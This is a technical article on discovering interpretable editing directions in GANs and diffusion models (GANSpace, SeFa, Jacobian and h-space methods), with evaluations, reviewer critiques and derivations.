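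This is because the synthesis network builds an image from coarse to fine, starting at a resolution of 4 × 4 and doubling it until it reaches 1024 × 1024, with two layers at each size. Karras and colleagues generated faces using one person's $w$ at some resolutions and another person's $w$ at the rest. The coarsest layers, up to 8 × 8, carried over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. The 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers carried over mainly the colours. Each layer of StyleGAN also normalises its activations before applying its own settings, which stops one layer's settings from directly affecting the next layer. A change restricted to layers 0 to 2 can therefore turn the head while the later layers keep most of the original face. During training, StyleGAN generated some images from two different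 codes, so the network can handle layers that receive conflicting inputs.

The effects of other components can be separated by layer in the same way. The fifth component changes lighting, age and hairstyle, but when applied from layer 5 onwards it changes mostly the lighting. The eleventh, applied at layers 7 and 8, changes hair colour.

BigGAN was not designed with such a mechanism, but its layers take $z$ directly, so one can give different layers different codes. Härkönen and colleagues found the result subjectively more entangled than in StyleGAN, perhaps because BigGAN was not trained with mixed codes. They still found controls for the lushness of foliage, the time of day and the clouds. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) uses a similar restriction in a newer kind of model, which represents a person's identity as a set of vectors called tokens. PCA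 on all the tokens together gave smooth changes in apparent age that often altered several parts of the face, whereas PCA on one token at a time often gave local controls, such as one for eye colour.

### The person at the sliders

PCA finds and orders the components, and a person then chooses which layers to edit and names the resulting changes. Härkönen and colleagues released code with an interactive viewer for this. The user moves a slider, looks at the images, adjusts the first or last layer of the edit, and types in a name if the change seems worth naming.

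Eighteen layers have 171 possible runs of consecutive layers, and with 512 components that makes 87,552 candidate edits, so nobody looks at them all. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, which the conference published, Härkönen and colleagues explain that certain ranges of layers tend to be useful. When they needed a particular edit to compare with an earlier method, it took them at most five minutes to find a component and its layers.

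The user must also decide how far each slider may go, measured in standard deviations of its component. The first ten or so components work between about −2 and 2, and beyond that the images become unrealistic. But a control for the roundness of the face, made from the 38th component at layers 0 to 4, works from −20 to 20. Later components have smaller standard deviations, so a step of twenty standard deviations may not be very large, but it is still far outside anything the mapping network would produce by chance. A component's variance is therefore a poor guide to how far an edit can go.

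The right name for a component depends on the layers where it is applied and the kind of image it changes. The first face component changes gender when applied at every layer, but Härkönen and colleagues called the edit "makeup" when the same component was applied only at layer 8. In BigGAN, a component that makes the image bluer suggests winter in some classes and night in others.

People using the method for other work have found sorting the directions a burden. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) wanted sliders to study what image-reading language models associate with, among other things, a "trustworthy" face. They decided against GANSpace because many of its directions remain entangled. Instead, they used a newer method to train 64 sliders for each type of image, and then picked ten by hand.

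### Traces of the training photographs

Some edits still changed more than one attribute, even when limited to chosen layers. Making a car sportier also put it on a more open road, and making it more of a family car put it in the woods or on a city street. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. At the extreme "male" end of the gender edit, the person appeared in front of a microphone, while the "female" end gave a more frontal portrait.

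Other edits failed on certain faces. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and "makeup" and "lipstick" had little or no effect on men. Härkönen and colleagues also varied the first component, roughly masculinity, together with the nineteenth, roughly age, and could get every combination except a masculine little boy.

Härkönen and colleagues suspect that the training photographs cause these combined changes. Carmakers photograph sports cars on open roads, and a face collection may contain few children with wrinkles or men with lipstick. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper argued that a changing background is not a flaw if the dataset has no sports cars on the original background, and suggested using such edits to study less familiar datasets. No component moved the faces sideways or up and down, as one would expect from photographs that all have the face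 in the same position, so the lack of an edit can also be informative about the dataset.

For the cars and microphones, though, this explanation came after the fact, and nobody checked it by counting the microphones in the training set. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) give better evidence for the general idea in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*. They trained latent directions in BigGAN to reproduce simple edits such as zooming or brightening, and measured how far each edit could go in 100 ImageNet classes. Edits went further in classes whose training photographs varied more in the property being edited. Laptops, which were photographed at all sizes, could be enlarged or shrunk more than robins. A colour direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines.

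The correlation between the variety of the photographs and the reach of the edit was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal position. Squaring these correlations shows that variety accounts for only 8% to 35% of the differences between classes, so other factors must matter a lot. Jahanian and colleagues also added shifted, zoomed and rotated copies of handwritten digits to the training set of a small GAN, and its edits then came closer to their targets. They could not get any version of this to work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

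A GAN can sometimes produce combinations that are missing from its training data. Jahanian and colleagues, for example, used StyleGAN to produce green faces, which do not appear in the training photographs. A failed edit is a reason to check the data for the combination, but it does not prove that the combination is missing.

### What the reviewers doubted

The four NeurIPS reviewers agreed that the method was simple and the pictures were attractive. Three of them pointed out that nearly all the evidence was qualitative. One reviewer wondered how many directions the authors had tried before finding one that looked like "glasses", and called the selection a "very manual, subjective, and tedious process".

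The reviewer who recommended rejection raised the most damaging objection, which was that the controls might come from restricting edits to a few layers, making PCA unnecessary. The plain coordinate axes of $w$, restricted to a few layers, might work just as well. Härkönen and colleagues replied that in their experience coordinate axes were no more interpretable than random directions, but they did not run the comparison. Two other reviewers came to share the concern after reading the reply. The conference accepted the paper anyway, and its meta-review called the PCA directions reasonable and effective in practice.

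Voynov and Babenko (2020) had already provided some of the missing evidence in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*. They asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to judge directions in four GANs. A direction passed if it had the same effect on different images and changed a single, easily named factor. The "trained" directions in the table come from their method, which looks for directions whose effects a second network can distinguish.

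| Share judged interpretable | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Trained directions | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The reviewer was right about BigGAN, though Härkönen and colleagues were right elsewhere. The design of the network may explain the difference. The original BigGAN feeds different parts of its code to different layers, so moving along one coordinate axis is already a layer-wise edit. This would fit the finding that the interpretable axes mostly changed colour or texture. The deeper version that Härkönen and colleagues used feeds the whole code to every layer. If this explanation is right, it supports the reviewer's suspicion that restricting an edit to certain layers matters a great deal.

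The evidence for StyleGAN2 points the other way. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) examined the effect of changing single coordinates of $w$. They also tried changing a coordinate at only one layer, which is close to the comparison the reviewer wanted. These changes usually altered several attributes at once. They got cleaner controls from the individual settings that each layer computes from $w$. They did not test whether principal components beat coordinate axes when both act on the same layers.

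Later studies tested GANSpace's edits. In *LatentCLR* (2021), Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues ran an automatic smile detector on 500 generated faces. The average score was 0.74, and GANSpace's smile edit raised it to 0.99 in one direction and lowered it to 0.05 in the other. The lipstick score rose from 0.43 to 0.58 in one direction and fell to 0.35 in the other. Both edits therefore change the intended attribute, but the scores don't measure side effects. Yüksel and colleagues also inspected images by eye and found that rotating a husky with GANSpace tended to make its tongue stick out and that zooming added objects to the background. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) reports similar side effects for the top ten face components, where changing gender, age or glasses also altered the background or the position of the face.

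*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) replaces PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) to reduce the mixing. ICA looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular. With 100 components on StyleGAN2 faces, the edits looked better separated, and they included body weight and brightness, which PCA had not produced. On a smaller GAN, the number of components made little difference. It is a bit surprising that ICA helped, because the principal coordinates are already close to independent and ICA cannot separate Gaussian components. Palaev and colleagues judged the separation by eye. Their numerical score compares the edited images with the originals, so a weaker edit would also improve it.

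Härkönen and colleagues had suggested a cleaner test in their reply to the reviewers, using computer-generated images whose attributes are known. Khrulkov and colleagues ran such a test and scored it with the mutual information gap, which is 1 when each attribute has its own coordinate. Besides the simple objects and cars, they tried pictures of a robot arm, where the PCA directions averaged 0.160. On a more complex set of rendered scenes, the PCA directions averaged 0.190 and the weight-based directions averaged 0.448. The test did not limit components to the layer ranges that had separated head rotation from gender.

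## SeFa: directions read from the weights

The weight-based directions in that test come from SeFa ("semantic factorization"), which Shen and Zhou proposed in 2020 and published at CVPR in 2021. SeFa needs no sample images. It computes the singular vectors of a weight matrix from the trained generator, which takes less than a second per model.

### One matrix for every image

The first step of many GAN generators is *affine*, meaning that it multiplies the code by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector:

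$$y = Az + b .$$

Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b - (Az + b) = \alpha A n .$$

Neither $z$ nor $b$ appears in the result, so the edit changes $y$ in the same way for every image, and the Jacobian of this step is $A$ at every code. Shen and Zhou look for the unit vector $n$ that maximises $\|An\|^2 = n^T A^T A n$. As with any Jacobian, the solution is the eigenvector of $A^T A$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the first right singular vector of $A$.

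For $k$ directions, SeFa's stated objective is to maximise the sum of the $\|An_i\|^2$, requiring only that each $n_i$ has length 1. This sum is largest when all $k$ vectors equal the top eigenvector. To get distinct directions, SeFa instead takes the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

The choice of $A$ depends on the network. In PGGAN, an older GAN whose code enters only at the first layer, $A$ maps the code to the first grid of activations. In StyleGAN, each layer $\ell$ of the synthesis network has its own affine map $A_\ell$ from the intermediate code $w$ to a *style*, the values with which that layer adjusts its activations. SeFa stacks the matrices of the chosen layers on top of one another:

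$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_L \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} A_\ell^T A_\ell .$$

The top direction then maximises the total squared change in the styles of those layers. For BigGAN, which uses the code both at the start and in later layers, SeFa combines the two approaches.

The released code, as copied on Hugging Face, scales each row of $A$ to length 1 before computing the eigenvectors, a step that the formula omits. When the codes are standard Gaussian, the length of a row is the standard deviation of the corresponding output, so this is the usual statistical correction for differences in units of measurement. In the age-and-glasses example, multiplying the "glasses" output by ten would no longer move the top direction. The scaling also prevents a few outputs with very large weights from determining the result.

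### PCA on the weights

Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argue that SeFa is approximately PCA with the rows of $A$ as the data. PCA also subtracts the average row and divides by the number of rows minus one. The division doesn't change the eigenvectors, so apart from the row scaling, the methods differ only in the subtraction, which has little effect if the average row is close to zero.

They also compared the methods on DiverGAN, which generates images from a text description and a random code. SeFa, ordinary PCA, and GANSpace run on 10,000 outputs of the first layer gave almost identical directions, some with the sign reversed. SeFa and GANSpace should agree, because on a linear layer GANSpace's regression recovers, up to a little sampling noise, the right singular vectors of $A$, which SeFa computes directly.

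In StyleGAN, though, GANSpace runs PCA on $w$, so its directions depend only on the covariance $C$ of the $w$ vectors, whereas SeFa's depend only on the weights of the synthesis network. A direction along which $w$ varies widely may have little effect on the styles, and the reverse can also happen. The covariance of the styles is $ACA^T$, so finding the directions in which the styles vary most requires both $A$ and $C$.

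Like SeFa, *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) avoids sampling by computing editing paths directly from a generator's weights. The method lets the user decide whether zooming in may shift the object off centre, and it calculates how far an edit can go before the image degrades.

### Ten annotators and fifty directions

To test whether people could understand SeFa's directions, Shen and Zhou generated 2,000 images from each of five models and edited them along the top 50 directions from the bottom, middle and top layers. The bottom layers are those closest to the start of the network. Ten annotators judged how many directions caused an obvious change and how many were meaningful.

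| Model | Bottom layers (0–1) | Middle layers (2–5) | Top layers (6 onwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12/12 | 26/26 | 38/50 |
| Cats | 14/15 | 21/28 | 47/50 |
| Cars | 10/10 | 16/22 | 22/34 |
| Churches | 15/15 | 18/26 | 48/50 |
| Streetscapes | 9/9 | 12/18 | 15/36 |

The caption probably has the two numbers swapped. According to it, the first counts obvious changes and the second counts meaningful ones, which for the top layers on anime faces would mean that 50 directions were meaningful but only 38 changed the image obviously. More likely, all 50 had an obvious effect and the annotators found 38 of them meaningful. On streetscapes, 36 directions would then have had an obvious effect, with 15 of them meaningful.

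On this reading, 401 of the 750 directions had an obvious effect, and 323 of those were meaningful. In the bottom layers, only 61 of 250 directions had an obvious effect, but the annotators understood all but one of them. In the top layers, 220 had an obvious effect, and the annotators understood 170. In Shen and Zhou's examples from the car model, the bottom layers changed the orientation, the middle layers the shape and the top layers the appearance. For streetscapes, they changed the viewpoint, trees and weather respectively.

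They did not report how random directions would have scored. This matters because Voynov and Babenko's judges, who applied a stricter rule, still passed 29% of random directions on celebrity faces.

### One direction for gender and glasses

A second test compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, a supervised method that finds directions by training classifiers on labelled codes. Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 random codes of a PGGAN face generator along each direction and used a separately trained image classifier to measure the change in five attributes. The last column below shows how much each InterFaceGAN direction changed the attribute it was trained for.

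| SeFa direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile | InterFaceGAN, intended attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Age | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Glasses | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Smile | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

SeFa changes pose and gender almost as much as the supervised method, InterFaceGAN, but its gender direction also changes age by 0.46, against 0.20 for InterFaceGAN's. The "gender" and "glasses" rows are identical, so they must be the same direction. Shen and Zhou describe this as age and glasses sharing a direction. The direction does change age a lot, but the row labelled "age" belongs to a different one. The shared direction barely affects glasses, and even the smile direction has a larger effect on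 them, with the opposite sign.

Their explanation is that adding glasses causes too small a variation to rank highly under SeFa's objective. That can only be part of the explanation, because the same paper shows SeFa adding glasses in a StyleGAN face generator. The variation is measured as the change in the output of the generator's first step, which differs from model to model, and they did not report its size. Using labels did not fully solve the problem either, because InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changed gender by 0.37 and glasses by only 0.24.

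SeFa did somewhat better than GANSpace on StyleGAN faces. Its re-scoring result was 0.38, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace, and users preferred its edits in 59% of 2,000 comparisons. Image quality was about the same, with an FID of 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace. Shen and Zhou used the same editing formula for both methods, apparently without choosing which layers to edit, which GANSpace relies on to separate attributes. The comparison may therefore understate what a person can do with GANSpace.

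SeFa did worse in a later test. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, measured how each direction's effect was divided among six attributes, including the person's identity. For SeFa's pose direction, 48% of the measured change was in pose and 44% in identity. For its age direction, only 22% was in age, while 43% was in identity and 27% in pose.

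They blame the uneven singular values of $A$, which concentrate much of the variation in the first few directions and so mix several attributes together. To fix this, they set a chosen number of singular values to 1 and the rest to 0, then fine-tune the generator for 1% of its original training steps. This raised the share of the age direction's effect that fell on age to 67% and lowered the share that fell on identity to 2%.

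The age-and-glasses example shows why this might help. Setting both singular values of $A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ to 1 turns it into the identity matrix, so each coordinate controls one attribute. But every direction then has an effect of the same size, so the eigenvectors of $A^TA$ are no longer unique, and any perpendicular pair of directions serves as well as the "age" and "glasses" axes. Since the singular values can no longer identify the useful directions in the fine-tuned networks, those directions must depend partly on the starting point or the training.

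### What the later layers add

SeFa measures changes at the first step, but people look at the finished image. Let $H$ be the rest of the generator, so that $G(z) = H(Az + b)$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole generator is $J_H A$, and the squared change in the pixels for a small step $n$ is proportional to

$$n^T A^T \big(J_H^T J_H\big) A n .$$

SeFa leaves out the bracketed matrix, which in effect assumes that the later layers amplify all changes in $y$ equally. Suppose that $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and that the later layers multiply them by 1 and 10. SeFa ranks the first coordinate higher, although the second has a larger effect on the image (10 versus 3). Adding a pair of glasses could be a change like the second, small in $y$ but large in the image. The stacked matrices in StyleGAN have the same problem, because equal changes to the styles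 of two layers may not be equally visible.

Including more layers did not reliably help in the tests by Khrulkov and colleagues. DeepSpectral beat SeFa only on the simple 3D objects. SeFa scored higher on the cars, the robot arm (0.198 against 0.155) and the complex rendered scenes (0.448 against 0.352). On those scenes it also beat the better of two InfoStyleGAN models, which scored 0.404 despite being trained specifically to separate attributes. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding layers, because DeepSpectral relied on a Jacobian from a single point.

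*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) measured how much the Jacobian of a whole GAN varies across hundreds of positions in each of several latent spaces. It took the eigenvectors of the generator's metric at one position and calculated how strongly the image changed along them at another. The results were similar enough that averaging the metrics over positions gave a meaningful global one. This supports using the same directions for every image, as SeFa does. Ramesh and colleagues found that the first eigenvector changes hair in one picture and pose in another, which is compatible with this result because the most sensitive directions can form roughly the same subspace everywhere while their order within it changes.

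The clearest loss is control over where an edit happens. The rows of $A$ correspond to activations or style values, and a style value affects a whole channel of activations at once, so the matrix gives no way to select the mouth. Shen and three of the co-authors of LowRankGAN returned to the Jacobian of the full generator in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*. With $J_f$ for the pixels inside a box and $J_b$ for the rest, they maximise

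$$\frac{n^T J_f^T J_f\, n}{n^T J_b^T J_b\, n} .$$

A rough box around the mouth in one generated face was enough to find directions for lipstick and for closing the mouth, and these directions also worked on other faces. In BigGAN, a small box gave control over a bird's beak.

### Weights in a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no single affine step through which the code enters, because it runs the same network many times. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, instead decompose the weights of a *self-attention* layer, which lets each position in the image use information from the others. If the rows of $Z$ are the activations at the different positions, the layer computes queries $Q = ZW_Q$, keys $K = ZW_K$ and values $V = ZW_V$. Comparing queries with keys gives a matrix of weights $S$, and the output is $SV$, so each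 position receives a weighted average of the values. The editing directions are the top eigenvectors of

$$C = W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K + W_V^T W_V .$$

The corresponding formula is exact for SeFa, but here it relies on several approximations. Anand and colleagues assume that during the noisier part of generation, between $0.5T$ and $0.8T$, the activations are roughly *whitened*, with equal variance in every direction and no correlations. They also assume that $S^TS$ is close to the identity on average. Since attention weights are never negative and each row sums to 1, this second assumption would require almost every position to attend to a single, different position, which whitening does not guarantee. The formula is also inconsistent, since its last term changes from $W_VW_V^T$ to $W_V^TW_V$ between two consecutive equations. These matrices have the same eigenvalues but generally different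 eigenvectors, and which one is right depends on whether the software stores the weights or their transpose.

The edits nevertheless scored higher than those of four other methods in a test of 15 directions on 100 face images. Structural similarity to the original image (SSIM) was 0.92, against 0.90 for the next best method, and the identity score was 0.82, against 0.78. A weak edit would also score well on these two measures, so the more convincing result is directional CLIP, which checks whether the image changed as a text description says it should. On that measure the edits scored 0.75, against 0.65 for the next best method.

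An edit took 3 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for the null-space method from *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*. That is a 96% reduction, although the abstract reports 60%. The leading eigenvectors changed broad attributes such as age and gender, and later ones changed smaller regions of the face. Anand and colleagues do not explain how they matched eigenvectors to attributes.

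## Both methods in one diffusion model

Haas and colleagues applied PCA and Jacobian analysis to activations from the same layer of a diffusion model, released by Google, that generates celebrity faces. The differences between the two methods' edits therefore come from the methods and not from the network.

### The narrowest layer

The network that predicts the noise in a diffusion model is often a *U-Net*. Its first half shrinks the image in stages while storing more values (channels) at each position, and its second half enlarges the result back to the original size. *Skip connections* carry activations from each stage of the first half directly to the matching stage of the second, so fine detail does not have to pass through the narrow middle. In the face model, the input has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 values. The narrowest layer, or bottleneck, has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768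 values. The bottleneck's activation at denoising step $t$ is $h_t$, and $h_T, \dots, h_1$ together form the h-space.

*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) showed that adding a vector $\Delta h_t$ to $h_t$ edits the image. It used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to find the vectors. A vector that made one face smile also made other faces smile. Scaling it changed the strength of the smile, reversing it had the opposite effect, and adding the vectors for two attributes changed both. Averaging the vectors over 20 faces, and then over the denoising steps, made almost no difference. *RemEdit Efficient Diffusion Editing with Riemannian Geometry* (Adhikarla, 2026) argues that a curved geometry explains this stability better than linearity does, but straight-line edits were enough for both methods in this section.

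One detail of these edits is in dispute. A denoising step without added noise computes

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\, P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise and $P_t$ is the network's current estimate of the clean image. The predicted noise enters twice, with opposite signs. If $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.505$, a change $\Delta\epsilon$ in the predicted noise contributes $-0.711\,\Delta\epsilon$ through $P_t$ and $+0.704\,\Delta\epsilon$ through the other term, so nearly all of it cancels. Kwon and colleagues therefore edit only $P_t$, which takes two runs of the network per step, one with the added vector and one without.

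*Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) also reports that editing both terms changes the image very little. Haas and colleagues edited both terms, which takes only one run per step, and got edits very similar to those from editing one term after adjusting the strength. The two findings may be compatible, because the cancellation argument covers a single step and the small change that remains can build up over many steps, particularly if the added vector is larger.

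### What the bottleneck leaves out

To see what the bottleneck activations $h_t$ control, Haas and colleagues swapped them between two faces at every sampling step. They mostly used the version of the sampling process that adds fresh noise at every step, so an image depends on both the starting noise and the noise added later. They kept all of this noise fixed for each face and swapped only $h_t$. The faces exchanged high-level content, including gender, but each background stayed in place.

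The skip connections make this possible by letting information about the background reach the output without passing through the bottleneck. This bypass also limits what any search in h-space can find. Kwon and colleagues had similarly noticed that their edits changed the main object but seldom the objects around it or the overall style.

Style may be less of a problem in other models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) guides pictures towards an artist's style using the h-space of a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of the image. In that h-space, the activations for different artists formed well-separated clusters, even for very noisy images. *Training Free Content Injection Using H Space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, 2024) uses the h-space to put the content of one image into another.

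A diffusion model without a U-Net may have no such bottleneck. In the doctoral thesis *Deep Generative Models for Faces and Expressions*, which reprints the paper, Haas (2023) cautions that the methods do not immediately carry over to other architectures.

### One PCA per denoising step

For PCA, Haas and colleagues generated many random faces and stored $h_t$ for each face at every step. They then ran a separate PCA for each step $t$, treating each activation as one long vector of 32,768 values. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is the $j$-th component at step $t$, the $j$-th edit uses all of these together:

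$$h_t \;\to\; h_t + \gamma\, p_j^{(t)} \qquad \text{for } t = T, \dots, 1,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength.

Joining components by rank could go wrong in two ways. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so $p_j^{(t)}$ might make the face older at one step and younger at the next, and the changes would partly cancel. The order of the components might also change between steps. If gender has the largest variance at some steps and pose at others, the first edit would mix the two. Ramesh and colleagues had a similar problem when they followed an eigenvector by rank and it led them from one attribute to another.

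The published procedure does not match components across time steps. Some PCA software fixes signs by a rule, such as making the largest entry positive, which would help as long as the same entry remained the largest. It would be safer to compare each component with those of the neighbouring step and flip or reorder components where necessary. One could also join each face's activations from all the steps into a single vector and run PCA once. The covariance between steps would then fix the relative signs.

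The mismatch cannot have been severe for the components that Haas and colleagues show, because they give smooth, recognisable edits. The first component changes gender, the second pose, the fourth age and the tenth smiling. GANSpace's first two components for StyleGAN2 faces also involved gender and head rotation, although StyleGAN2 has a different design and was trained on different photographs. This suggests that the order depends largely on how portraits vary.

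As a control, Haas and colleagues moved activations along random directions by the same distance as along the first two components. The random directions changed the image only slightly at that distance, and moving further quickly degraded it. Random directions are a weak control here, as they were for GANSpace's cats, because in 32,768 dimensions a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given component, typically with an inner product of about 0.006.

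Haas mentions that Park and colleagues, working at the same time, got severe distortions when they applied PCA to a smaller, sum-pooled version of the h-space. Haas suspects that the pooling caused the distortions.

### The Jacobian of the predicted noise

For the Jacobian, Haas and colleagues needed only one face. At each denoising step they looked for the small changes to $h_t$ that have the greatest effect on the predicted noise. They held the noisy image $x_t$ fixed, and with it everything that travels through the skip connections, so that

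$$J_t = \frac{\partial\, \epsilon_t(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t} .$$

This matrix has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries.

Predicted noise is an odd thing to measure, since nobody looks at it. But with $x_t$ fixed, the estimate of the clean image depends on $h_t$ only through the predicted noise, and differentiating the formula for $P_t$ gives

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial h_t} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\; J_t .$$

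The two Jacobians differ only by a scalar factor. This factor rescales all the singular values equally and leaves the right singular vectors and their order unchanged, so the changes to $h_t$ that most affect the predicted noise also most affect the predicted clean image. The factor falls during generation, from about 10 when $\alpha_t = 0.01$, near the start, to about 0.1 when $\alpha_t = 0.99$, near the end.

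The predicted clean image is not the finished one. $J_t$ covers a single run of the network, and later steps can strengthen or remove a change. Measuring the effect on the finished image would require differentiating through all the remaining steps.

To find the first $k$ singular vectors without building $J_t$, the procedure, called *subspace iteration*, extends power iteration to several vectors:

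1. Draw $k$ random vectors in h-space, make them perpendicular and of length 1, and put them in the columns of a matrix $V$.
2. Use forward-mode differentiation to compute $U = J_t V$, the change in the predicted noise along each column.
3. Take the inner product of the predicted noise with each column of $U$, treating $U$ as constant, and differentiate with respect to $h_t$ in reverse mode. This gives $J_t^T U = J_t^T J_t V$.
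4. Compute the SVD of the result. Its left singular vectors become the new $V$, and its singular values are estimates of $\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2$.
5. Return to step 2 until the vectors settle.

The SVD in step 4 takes little compute because the matrix has only $k$ columns. It keeps the vectors perpendicular and sorts them by their effect. At the exact solution, $J_t^T J_t V = V\Sigma^2$, so another round changes nothing. If memory is short, a slower version computes the vectors in small batches and removes from each new batch the part that lies along the vectors already found.

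Each denoising step has its own Jacobian, and so its own list of vectors. Haas and colleagues take a vector from one step and add it at every step. Taking three vectors from each of 50 steps, for example, would give a user 150 candidate edits to look through. Using the same vector throughout avoids the problem of matching signs and ranks between steps, which arises with the PCA edits because they use a different vector at each step. A vector that has a large effect at one step may not have one at the others, but Kwon and colleagues found that a time-averaged vector works nearly as well as separate vectors for each step, which makes it less surprising that the edits succeed.

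### Choosing a region

A user can also direct the search to one part of the image. The predicted noise has the same pixel grid as the image, so a mask $M$, with ones inside the chosen region and zeros elsewhere, can remove everything outside it:

$$J_t^{\text{masked}} = \frac{\partial\, \big(M \odot \epsilon_t(x_t, h_t)\big)}{\partial h_t},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The rest of the procedure stays the same. With masks over the eyes, the hair and the eyebrows, Haas and colleagues found edits to each of these features.

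The masked Jacobian ranks directions by how much they change the chosen region, regardless of how much they change the rest of the image. Suppose one direction changes the eyes by 3 units and the rest of the face by 10, while another changes the eyes by 2 and nothing else. The first ranks higher, though a person who wants to edit the eyes would prefer the second. LowRankGAN dealt with this by subtracting directions that affect the surroundings. *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for diffusion models by projecting the Jacobian of the chosen region into a low-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the other regions.

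### Whole faces and single features

Even without a mask, the Jacobian's edits were mostly local. They opened or closed the eyes and mouth, raised the eyebrows, shifted the gaze or produced a frown. None of the PCA edits did anything as specific as closing the eyes, and smiling was the only one that Haas and colleagues found to be confined to one part of the face. (The difference between a variance over many faces and a sensitivity at one face probably has much to do with this.)

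Each Jacobian direction came from one face but often worked on others. Haas and colleagues applied several of them to a selection of other faces, without changing the strength, and saw the same local changes. Unlike in the test of LowRankGAN's eye-closing direction, they did not count successes, so we can't tell from this test how often a direction fails to transfer.

The good results also depend on the data. CelebA's faces are aligned, so the eyes are always in roughly the same place, and a given entry of $h_t$ describes roughly the same part of the face in every sample. Haas and colleagues also tried models of churches and bedrooms, where the layout varies much more, and found the principal directions less interpretable. The h-space of such models still contains changes that people can name, since Kwon and colleagues used text descriptions to turn churches into temples and factories and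 to give bedrooms the look of a hotel. The changes people would ask for don't always seem to be the ones with the most variance.

The methods return unlabeled vectors for faces too. Haas and colleagues state that someone has to interpret the vectors' effects manually, and they offer a supervised method for users who already know which attribute they want.

### Directions from labelled faces

The supervised method needs $n$ faces with the attribute, say glasses, and $n$ without it. The direction is the average difference between their activations:

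$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(q_i^{+} - q_i^{-}\big),$$

where $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$ each contain the bottleneck activations of one face at all steps. To avoid labelling by hand, Haas and colleagues ran classifiers for 40 facial attributes and for head pose on generated faces, and took the faces with the highest and lowest scores for each attribute. A few examples were enough for a smile direction. When they used the starting noise $x_T$ as the code instead, a similar result took more than 200.

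These directions are already named, but they can still be entangled. Adding glasses also made people look older. Haas, like Shen and Zhou earlier, attributes this to the training photographs.

To separate two attributes with directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, Haas and colleagues subtract from $v_1$ the part that lies along $v_2$:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{v_1^T v_2}{\|v_2\|^2}\, v_2 .$$

For several unwanted attributes, they put the directions in the columns of a matrix $B$ and use $v = \big(I - B(B^TB)^{-1}B^T\big)v_1$. The inverse is necessary because labelled directions, unlike principal components, are generally not perpendicular to each other.

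This works perfectly in the age-and-glasses example. Age is $2z_1 + z_2$. The average code of old faces minus that of young faces points along $(2,1)$, because the part of a Gaussian code at right angles to $(2,1)$ is independent of age and averages to zero. A unit step along $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ raises age by 2.24 and glasses by 1.79. The direction for glasses is $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, and its inner product with the age direction is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the glasses direction from the age direction leaves a vector along $(2,-1)$, which changes age alone. Neither PCA nor the Jacobian could return this direction.

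The example relies on codes that vary equally in every direction. Activations in h-space vary more in some directions than in others, which is why PCA can pick out directions there. Differences between averages are therefore skewed towards the directions of high variance, so a step perpendicular to the glasses direction can still change the glasses a little.

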